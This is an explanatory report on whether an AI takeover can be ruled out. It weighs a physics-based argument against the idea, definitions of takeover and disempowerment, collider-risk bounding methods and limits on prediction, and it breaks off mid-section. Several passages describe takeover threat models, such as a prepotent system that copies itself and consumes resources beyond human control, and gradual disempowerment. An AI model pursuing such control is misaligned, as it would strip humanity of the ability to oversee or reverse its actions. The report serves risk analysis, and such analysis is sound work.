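# Can an AI takeover be ruled out? Limits of physics, limits of our knowledge of AI, and the case for precaution

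## The argument, and what "takeover" and "ruled out" mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Leading researchers disagree about whether the idea deserves any attention. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) cites the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Yann LeCun has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously.

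Most of this dispute is about how likely a takeover is. One could instead try to rule it out entirely, for example by finding a law of nature that prevents it. In January 2020 the computer scientist Mauro Vallati considered this idea in a short article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. He found the idea comforting but then identified a flaw in it, and he ended by recommending caution.

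### Vallati's argument, step by step

Vallati wrote informally and did not number his steps. Laid out in order, they come to something like this:

1. Intelligence, whatever else it includes, includes solving problems. Solving a problem takes prediction: one has to grasp the present situation, forecast how it will change, and foresee what one's own actions will do.
2. Quantum theory and chaos limit prediction. Physicists can say how long a quantity of a radioactive element will take to decay, but not when any single atom will. Nor can anyone know both the position and the momentum of a particle with complete accuracy.
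3. So a growing intelligence eventually reaches a point where its predictions stop improving, and there its growth stops as well. It cannot run away.
4. But the randomness may reflect human ignorance. Einstein thought that quantum theory left out "hidden variables", unknown quantities that fix what looks like chance. A sufficiently advanced machine might discover them, and then the ceiling would be gone.
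5. In practice AI looks weak. Its successes are "narrow": each system does one well-defined task, such as playing chess or driving a car.
6. Even so, people understand neither the universe nor the power of AI well enough to exclude the danger completely.
7. So it is perhaps better to play safe, and to work hard at making AI beneficial.

The remark about narrow systems was fair in 2020 but is now out of date. Even *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which discusses at length how AI might end humanity, judged the systems of the day too limited to do it. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, 2026) answers no, but still grants that an AI model will outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract, writing code or explaining a diagnosis with empathy.

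The ceiling in step 3 is a weaker part of the argument than it looks. At most, limits on prediction show that intelligence cannot grow forever. It could still grow until an AI system had a large enough lead over people to take over. Vallati gives the example of weather. Nobody can forecast it accurately far ahead, so an AI system could not outsmart humans by planning around such forecasts. That seems right, but humans came to dominate the other large animals without knowing the weather a month ahead, so dominance in general can't depend on that sort of foresight.

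If the ceiling doesn't protect us from a takeover, there is much less reason to appeal to hidden variables. Vallati introduces them to argue that a takeover might be possible even though, in his view, known physics rules it out. If known physics doesn't rule it out, a takeover would be a real possibility even in a thoroughly random universe, and the remaining doubt would be mostly about AI.

### Claims of fact and a claim about action

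The argument combines at least four claims: that known physics forbids a takeover, that known physics may be incomplete, that nobody knows how powerful AI is or could become, and that caution is therefore warranted. The first is a factual claim about the world, which physicists and computer scientists can investigate. The second and third are also factual, but they concern the state of human knowledge.

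A call for caution is a claim about what to do, so it doesn't follow from ignorance alone. It also needs a premise about how bad a takeover would be, what we would give up by taking precautions, and how to weigh the two when the probabilities are unclear. Vallati doesn't supply such a premise. The precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against serious harm before science has established it, is one attempt to do so.

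The gap is easy to miss because "we don't know, so play safe" sounds like common sense, but many people have concluded from the same ignorance that we needn't worry. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) gives this reasoning its own category, "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". It cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng as holding that the future is too uncertain for anyone to consider such worries meaningfully. Another computer scientist, Michael Littman, compared designing specific safeguards against human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject this reasoning because we can sometimes prepare for things that are hard to predict. They may well be right, but then the case for precaution depends on the value of preparation, since ignorance alone supports neither side.

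"Play safe" is also vague about how much precaution it means. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, holds that even a small chance of runaway machine intelligence is reason enough to think about what forms it might take and whether people could influence the outcome. "Play safe" could mean funding that work, which costs a few salaries, or halting AI development, which would cost far more.

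### Singularity, takeover, extinction

Vallati opens with a scenario he calls the "AI singularity", in which AI's abilities start to grow uncontrollably, AI takes over the world, and it wipes out humanity if it decides that people are an obstacle. Any of these three events could happen without the other two.

"Singularity" usually refers to runaway growth in machine intelligence. According to the University of Sydney, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined it in 1993 as the point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, accelerating too rapidly for humans to predict or control. The statistician I. J. Good had described the mechanism in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would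 design better ones again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers reserves the word "singularity" for Good's explosion, but notes that it is also used loosely for any technological change that speeds up until its consequences become unpredictable, and very strictly for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite.

The infinite version rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that machines do the research that makes computers faster, and that each doubling of speed takes two years of their own working time. The first doubling then takes two calendar years. After that the researchers run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

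2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers grants that this is impossible under the laws of physics, and would be impossible even in a classical universe with finite energy. He adds that human thought is unlikely to be near the physical limits, so an intelligence explosion that stopped well short of infinity could still far surpass human intelligence. Vallati's ceiling is therefore an objection to the strict singularity, but it counts against Good's version only if the ceiling is low.

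A takeover does not require an intelligence explosion. Critch and Krueger call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of humans could then stop or reverse the change, even if all its members agreed to try. They deliberately leave superintelligence out of the definition. They compare such a technology to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than it in any natural sense, because the virus only has to overwhelm or evade the immune system. Similarly, a system that copied itself and consumed resources too quickly for anyone to intervene might be unstoppable even if it were worse than people at many other things.

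A takeover also doesn't have to kill anyone. Critch and Krueger treat AI that humans could not survive as a subset of prepotent AI, although they expect that humans would most likely not survive an arbitrary prepotent system, because human bodies need such particular conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, and they want separate evidence for each. Extinction is the hardest to argue for, because people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster if people gradually handed over decisions until they had no realistic way to reverse the process, and they might go on living in material comfort. So a convincing argument that AI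 will not exterminate humanity would not rule out a takeover.

Bales distinguishes several ways people could lose power. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over humans and make them do things they would not otherwise do. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to find food and shelter, form social ties and build decent lives. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Of his terms, disenfranchisement is the closest to takeover.

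He also warns against assuming that powerful AI must leave people powerless. One person can gain power to get things done without others losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and the patients benefit too. He argues that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

The word "lasting" in the definition of takeover excludes some bad outcomes. Bales considers a system that subdues people only while it is moderately capable, when human labour is still useful to it and human resistance is still a threat, and that later leaves them alone. That would be terrible, but it would not be a takeover because the control would not last. The definition also excludes a group of humans who seize power with the help of obedient AI, since the humans would hold the control. Bales reserves "takeover"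 for cases where AI systems actively seize power. This section's definition is a little wider, and also covers control that gradually passes to AI systems through delegation, if people do not want the result and cannot undo it.

How bad a takeover would be affects how much precaution is justified, but not whether a takeover can happen. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes it a separate premise that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation, and concedes that one could question this premise. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Bales for the view that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of such a catastrophe.

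### What it takes to rule something out

"Possible", like "singularity", has several meanings. In their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner give the standard definitions of two kinds of possibility. A claim is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic, and physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature. Practical possibility is narrower, and depends on what someone can bring about with the means and time available.

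Suppose a commuter lives thirty kilometres from her office. It is logically impossible for her to both arrive by nine and not arrive by nine. It is physically impossible for her to make the trip in a hundred-thousandth of a second, because light would take ten times as long. The laws of nature do allow her to make it in five minutes, at 360 kilometres an hour, but she can't do that on her bicycle. She could if somebody built a fast enough railway.

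An AI takeover is logically possible, because the idea contains no contradiction. Critch and Krueger think that prepotent AI is probably physically possible too, because they see no reason why humans, the product of random evolution and natural selection, should be unsurpassable at controlling their surroundings. The most important question for policy is whether systems that somebody might build in the coming decades could take over. Physics could settle that question only by showing that a takeover is impossible.

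"We can't rule it out" is another kind of claim, about the evidence people have. A takeover could be physically impossible and still not ruled out, because nobody had found the proof. Vallati moves from what the universe permits to what people know about it, and the shift is easy to miss.

Saying that an event is "not ruled out" is a very weak claim by itself. No law of nature stops a fair coin from landing heads a thousand times in a row, but the probability is 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>, and nobody plans for it. Nobody can rule out a fire at home this year either, but buying a smoke alarm is sensible because a fire is far more probable and would destroy a lot.

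Ruling out an AI takeover therefore means showing that its probability over a stated period is below a stated number, after allowing for the chance that the argument for that number is wrong. This standard is demanding, though it falls short of certainty, which nobody could supply. Choosing the number also requires a value judgement that cannot be derived from physics, because a one-in-a-thousand chance may be acceptable for missing a train but not for losing humanity's future.

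If nobody can show that the probability of a takeover is below one in a million, it does not follow that it is above one in a million. It might be far lower, for reasons nobody has worked out. Vallati's closing admission is of a failure to establish such a bound, and it includes no estimate of the risk.

This report therefore starts with the standard for ruling out a takeover, looking at how physicists have set such bounds for other feared catastrophes and how far the fallibility of an argument weakens the bound it supports. It then considers possible ways to meet that standard. A physical limit would be the most powerful if it held, because it would close every route to a takeover at once. Without one, researchers can examine the routes individually, or measure whether real AI systems have the abilities a takeover would require. The rule of action comes after these methods because it depends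 on how much risk they leave.

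## How physicists have ruled out catastrophes, and the chance that the argument is wrong

Vallati's argument suggests that people would have to understand the universe much better before they could rule out an AI takeover. Physicists have several times had to decide whether a new kind of bomb test or particle collider might destroy the Earth. Their physics was incomplete each time, but they still found arguments that most experts accept. So we can rule something out despite a gap in our knowledge if we have an argument that doesn't depend on the missing knowledge.

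### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the 1940s scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. That energy might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen reacted too, and the reaction might then spread around the world.

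Three Manhattan Project scientists, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, wrote up the relevant calculations in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses energy. But very hot air radiates energy, which escapes because air is transparent to the radiation. In their abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they conclude that "energy losses to radiation always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".

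Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three scientists assumed that two nuclei react whenever they touch. Wherever else they were unsure, they also chose the more dangerous assumption. If the reaction dies out even under these assumptions, it would also die out at the true rate.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the theoretical physicist Adrian Kent (2003) calls this a fairly definitive refutation, but he notes that the three scientists conceded a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, and they did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

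In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent could not see how anyone had calculated such a figure, so in 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that the analysis was definitive and implied no meaningful probability. He said Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large.

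### Letting nature run the experiment

The question came up again with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, which smashes gold nuclei together. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined three fears in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. If the vacuum, or empty space, is only temporarily stable, a violent enough collision might tip it into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light. Or a collision might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which could convert the ordinary matter around it into more strange matter.

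Theory gave reasons to dismiss all three, but theory is least certain in exactly the conditions that a new collider explores. Physicists therefore looked for evidence that depended on it less, and found it in cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly arrive from space. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that collisions at the collider's energy can cause a catastrophe.
2. Cosmic rays have been causing collisions at that energy, and at higher ones, for billions of years.
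3. If such collisions were dangerous, some of them would already have destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the stars.
4. These bodies are still here, so the chance of catastrophe per collision must be tiny.
5. Multiplying that chance by the number of collisions in the collider gives an upper limit on the risk.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the number of cosmic-ray collisions in nature with the number planned at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each square centimetre of the Earth's surface receives about 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> cosmic rays per second that are energetic enough to match the LHC's collisions. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> square centimetres and is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> of these cosmic rays have hit it. About 10<sup>17</sup>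 collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over their planned lifetimes. The Earth has therefore already undergone the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has undergone about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe together have undergone about 10<sup>31</sup>.

The limit is even stronger for a change in the vacuum, because such a change anywhere in the part of the universe that could have affected us would already have reached us. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate of 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions in that region, while RHIC was planned to produce 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Dividing the second number by the first limits the risk to 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup>.

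The cosmic-ray argument doesn't require a complete theory of particle physics. It even covers dangers nobody has thought of, provided that cosmic rays would produce them too. But it does require the natural collisions to resemble the artificial ones in every way that matters, and they differ in one important way. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving at great speed and may pass straight through the Earth, whereas two beams that meet head-on can create something slow enough to remain on Earth.

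Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this difference for black holes. They assumed that microscopic black holes would be stable, despite strong theoretical reasons to expect them to decay almost instantly. Most such black holes would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays created, with no visible harm. So they also assumed that the black holes were neutral, although they knew of no consistent theory that allowed this.

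That left the question of how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. The LHC could create black holes only if space had extra dimensions, and their growth depends on the distance beyond which gravity behaves in the familiar way. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), growth inside the Earth would take longer than the solar system will last. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them. But astronomers know that such stars survive for a billion years or more. The two ranges overlap, so the Earth is not in danger whatever the distance is. Like the Los Alamos scientists, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst case whenever they were uncertain, which meant the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible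 in the stars.

A result like this covers only one machine. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to redo the safety analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

Strangelets were harder to exclude from observation alone. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described several ways the limits could fail. One of them, which *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts, is that strangelets might last for more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. A strangelet from RHIC could then still destroy the Earth, while almost all of those created in space would decay before they had any effect astronomers could see.

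Jaffe and colleagues answered that no limit is possible if one may assume arbitrarily bad physics, and that the observations were never central to their case. For a strangelet to be dangerous, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough and carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Experts consider each of these conditions unlikely. That is a good argument, but it relies on theory, and the appeal to cosmic rays was supposed to reduce that reliance.

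### How small is small enough?

The RHIC physicists had produced limits, and some of them had called these limits reassuring. Kent asked what the limits would mean if the risk were as high as they allowed. One group of physicists had limited the chance of a strangelet catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life to 2 in 100 million, which sounds negligible. But the catastrophe would kill everyone, and about 6 billion people were alive at the time:

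2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> × 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 120 expected deaths

Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The leader of that group reportedly called it "absurd" to multiply the two numbers. But anyone who buys insurance makes a similar calculation, and people usually treat one enormous loss as at least as bad as many small ones with the same total.

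Other limits were much weaker. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (Kent, 2026) cites a limit of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of accidentally destroying the Earth, which still allows about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive. This figure appears to repeat an error that Kent corrected in 2015, when he added a note to his earlier paper saying that he had mistakenly doubled the Brookhaven panel's weakest limit. The limit should be 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. The correction hardly affects his point.

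Kent also found mistakes in how the physicists had interpreted their limits. One group had calculated a limit of 2 in 100 million for RHIC's planned ten years, and concluded that it could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million times as long, which raises the limit to 50 million × 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 1, so the limit would allow almost any probability of destroying the Earth in that time. An early version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". The panel removed the phrase after Kent's criticism, and in the later version it declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

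The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kent explains that the panel's figures correspond to a risk at which cosmic rays would have created, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon in its lifetime. At that risk, the Moon would still have had a probability of e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 37%, of surviving. An upper limit on the risk with 95% confidence would have to be about three times as high.

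For comparison, Kent used the British rules for storing radioactive waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to the death of everyone alive gives a limit of about 10<sup>−15</sup> per year, and he argued that the limit should be much lower if future generations count.

As Kent says repeatedly, none of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. The limits are only upper limits on the risk, which may have been zero. One can object that he gives little weight to the benefits of the research, and he partly concedes this. He argues that the limits were not enough by themselves to show that RHIC was safe, which seems right. The observations and the theory together might be enough, but then we need to know how far to trust the theory.

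### The chance that the argument is wrong

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Mangano once mentioned a figure of less than 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk. That figure would settle the matter if we could rely on it, but the chance that it rests on a mistake is far greater than 10<sup>−40</sup>.

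Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. X can happen in two ways: with the argument sound, or with the argument unsound. These exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things both hold is the probability of one of them, times the probability of the other given the first. So:

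P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report can give only this number, but the public wants to know P(X), the overall probability of the catastrophe.

Suppose that a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and we give it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. We also think that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, with a probability of one in a thousand. Then:

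P(X) = (10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 0.000001001

This is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the probability would still be one in a million even if the reported figure were 10<sup>−40</sup>, or if the report contained a claimed proof that the catastrophe was impossible. To get below that, we need either an argument less likely to be flawed, or a reason to expect no catastrophe even if the argument is flawed.

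How often do careful arguments turn out to be flawed? Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. A theory is the general background, such as Newton's mechanics. A model applies it to a particular case, for example by deciding which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation then produces the number. All three have to be good enough for the purpose, so

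P(A) = P(theory) × P(model|theory) × P(calculation)

and a weakness in any of them limits the whole.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age shows how a theory can fail. He worked from the rate at which the Earth loses heat and got 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay supplies more heat. The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 shows how a model can fail. The Los Alamos designers understood the theory but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA's loss of a Mars spacecraft in 1999 shows how a calculation can fail. One piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

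Ord and colleagues had to rely on indirect evidence for actual error rates. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. These figures are only a rough guide, because medicine differs from particle physics and many of the errors leave the main conclusion standing. Still, they make it hard to believe that a long argument has only a one-in-a-billion chance of a flaw. The strangelet argument behind the limit of 2 in 100 million took around 30 steps. Even if the chance of a mistake at each step were 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake would be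 about 0.3%.

After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw that made the argument for its safety unsound. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because even if such disasters were common, every observer would live on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using estimates of when planets form, and still put the risk below 10<sup>−12</sup> per year.

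### What this means for the LHC, and two objections

The world population was about 6.5 billion in 2008, so if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then P(X|not A) × P(not A), the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs, must be below about 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. *Probing the Improbable* assumes, for the sake of argument, only a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. The probability of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question of the LHC's safety.

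Ord and colleagues may have been too strict. A flaw in one part of a safety case doesn't make a speculative disaster likely. Giddings and Mangano's argument has three layers. For a disaster to happen, all three would have to fail, and dangerous black holes that the LHC can make would also have to be possible. One could reasonably put the chance of that far below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues praise this layered approach, but they insist that somebody should argue for the number, and that doing so takes more than theoretical physics.

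If the argument may be wrong, the true risk could be lower than reported as well as higher, and Ord and colleagues agree that this holds in general. But a reported risk of one in a billion can fall only slightly and could rise a great deal, so allowing for mistakes raises the estimate. For the same reason, someone who claims that a catastrophe is 99.9% certain should lower their estimate. The correction hardly matters for moderate estimates, since it might change 10% to 10.001%.

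Another objection is that any argument might be flawed, so we could never do anything. Ord and colleagues accept that some doubt always remains, but a second, independent argument can greatly reduce it. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But arguments are rarely fully independent. Kent points out that the observational limits on strangelets rest on theoretical assumptions, so if the theory is wrong, the theoretical and observational arguments may both fail.

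The formula also gives no reason to avoid everyday actions such as dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how that could end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. (The more general problem of tiny probabilities of enormous harm dominating every decision is called Pascal's mugging.) Ord and colleagues also consider what follows if their own argument is probably wrong. If there is a 90% chance that we should take the reported one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that we should use their one in a million, the combined risk is about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

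By this formula, arguments about AI have to be more reliable than arguments about colliders. Few experts expected a collider to cause a catastrophe in the first place, so the danger remains speculative even if the safety argument fails. If a proof that AI cannot take over fails, we are left with whatever we believed before the proof. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people claim for disaster from AI are "very far from tiny", though it also accepts that these figures are imprecise, contested and dependent on expert judgement. Suppose, for illustration, that someone would put the chance of a takeover at 5% without the proof. For the proof to bring that below one in a million, its chance of being flawed would have to be less than 1 in 50,000, and few arguments are that reliable.

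### Is there a cosmic-ray argument for AI?

AI has no natural record comparable to that of cosmic-ray collisions, and the most obvious substitute is our own experience. People have used AI systems for decades, and none has taken over. But those systems are weaker than the ones people worry about, whereas the most energetic cosmic rays exceed anything in the LHC. Our experience with AI is more like the record of earlier, smaller colliders. It is some evidence about systems as powerful as those already used, but much weaker evidence about more powerful ones.

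Evolution has also produced many intelligent animals, and only one species has come to dominate the others. This rarity isn't very reassuring, because that species is the most intelligent of them.

Some people have looked for evidence in the absence of visible alien civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. If intelligent species often built machines that overthrew them, we might expect some of those machines to spread through space and leave signs that astronomers could detect. Astronomers have found none, so perhaps AI takeovers are rare or impossible.

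The argument has the same form as the one from cosmic rays, but we lack the numbers that made that one work. Let N be the number of civilisations near enough to observe that have built advanced AI, q the chance that such a civilisation suffers a takeover, and v the chance that a takeover leads to something we could see. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing nothing is

(1 − qv)<sup>N</sup>

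Physicists measured the number of cosmic-ray trials and found more than 10<sup>22</sup> on the Earth alone. Here N, the number of civilisations with advanced AI, may be zero, and then we would see no takeovers whatever the value of q. Even if there have been ten such civilisations, half of all such civilisations lose control of their AI, and one takeover in a hundred is visible from here, the chance of seeing no takeovers is still about 95%. Someone who thought this scenario and one in which takeovers never happen were equally likely would lower the probability of the first from 50% to about 49% after looking and seeing none.

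If N were in the billions, an empty sky would be much stronger evidence. But civilisations that kept control of their machines could also spread through space, and we don't see them either. The simplest explanation is that few advanced civilisations of any kind are within view, which doesn't change our estimate of the danger from AI. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction also applies here, because if expanding machines had reached the Earth long ago, humans would probably not be here to observe the sky.

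Others draw the opposite conclusion and take the silence as a sign that technological civilisations tend to destroy themselves, perhaps through AI. This argument is no stronger, because machines that had replaced their makers could also spread and become visible, so a takeover doesn't explain the silence particularly well. The silence is therefore very weak evidence about AI in either direction.

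### Tests for an argument that rules out a takeover

- It should limit the probability of a takeover over a stated period, and the limit should still be acceptable once we multiply it by what we stand to lose.
- It should apply to AI systems that people might actually build in that period, including ones more capable than any we have observed.
- It should cover every route to a takeover, or show that the routes it leaves out are very unlikely.
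- It should hold up when we replace each unknown with the worst plausible value.
- Its defenders should say how likely it is to be flawed, in its theory, model or calculation, and how likely a takeover would be if it were.
- If it relies on a second argument for support, the two should not depend on the same assumptions.
- If it relies on the fact that nothing terrible has happened so far, it should allow for the possibility that nobody would have been left to notice.

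## Limits on prediction: quantum randomness and chaos

Vallati argues that intelligence has a limit because some quantum events are random and chaos makes small unknowns grow into large ones. Both effects are real, and together they limit what any intelligence can foresee. But his argument also requires that an AI system unable to predict the future could not take over, and that step is much weaker.

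### Quantum chance

Vallati gives the example of radioactive decay. If a substance has a half-life of one hour, each of its atoms has a 50% chance of decaying in the next hour. An atom that survives has a 50% chance of decaying in the hour after that, however old it is. In standard quantum theory, nothing about the atom determines in advance when it will decay, so no amount of study would reveal the time, unless Einstein was right about hidden variables.

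Large numbers of atoms are far more predictable. Out of N atoms, about N/2 will decay in the hour, give or take √N/2. For 100 atoms that means 50, give or take 5, an error of 10%. A few hundredths of a gram of a heavy metal contains about 10<sup>20</sup> atoms, so the error is about one part in ten billion.

The uncertainty principle also matters less for large things. It states that

Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2

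where Δx is the uncertainty in a particle's position, Δp is the uncertainty in its momentum (mass times velocity), and ħ is a constant of about 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. If we know where an electron is to within the width of an atom, its velocity is uncertain by at least 600 kilometres per second. For an 80-gram steel ball the same calculation gives a velocity so small that the ball would need about half a million years to drift by the width of one atom.

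So unless something magnifies quantum randomness, it would not hinder someone planning a takeover any more than it hinders someone building a bridge.

### How chaos magnifies small errors

Pinball shows how quickly this can happen. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, simplifies the game to a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between disks have a width L of 5 centimetres.

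Suppose that we are slightly wrong about the ball's path, by a distance d. The ball then hits the curved disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R. A bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error has grown to at least

d × 2L/R = 5d

Every bounce multiplies the error by five or more. An error the size of an atom, 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, grows after 12 bounces to at least 5<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, or 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so we can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. More thinking doesn't help, because the rules are already known and simple.

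AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as the limit that quantum theory sets on how precisely the ball's starting position can be known. For something as heavy as a pinball, the uncertainty principle is much less strict and would allow an error as small as about 10<sup>−17</sup> metres. But reducing the starting error ten million times would let us predict only about ten more bounces.

The same thing happens in any system where errors grow at a steady rate. The prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from past averages, is

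horizon = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose that errors in some system double every two days, and that we make our measurements a thousand times more precise. Since log<sub>2</sub>(1,000) is about 10, we can predict about ten doublings, or 20 days, further ahead. To gain another 20 days, we need another thousandfold improvement, which makes our measurements a million times more precise than they were at first. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes the returns to better data as only logarithmic.

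### Why the weather is harder still

The formula sets no upper limit on how far ahead one could in principle forecast with good enough instruments. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1969) proposed that for some fluids there is such a limit. Observers would be unable to tell such a fluid from one that behaves randomly, even if it followed deterministic laws.

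The reason is that small errors grow faster than large ones. The atmosphere contains swirls of every size, and an error in a small swirl spoils the forecast of a slightly larger one in roughly the time the small one takes to turn over. *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability* (Sun and Zhang, 2020) combines two cases. Among weather systems thousands of kilometres across, the turnover time is about the same at every size, so each time the error is confined to swirls half as large, the forecast lasts longer by the same amount, as in the simple formula. Below a few hundred kilometres, smaller swirls turn over faster, and each halving of size cuts the turnover time to about 63% of what it was.

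Suppose that the first halving in this range buys ten hours of extra forecast. The next buys 6.3 hours, the next 4, and so on:

10 + 6.3 + 4.0 + 2.5 + … ≈ 27 hours

Infinitely many improvements would together extend the forecast by little more than a day. (The ten hours are only for illustration, but the sum is finite whatever the first term is.) So a thousandfold improvement in measurement, which added 20 days under the simple formula, may add much less in the real atmosphere.

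### How firm is the two-week limit?

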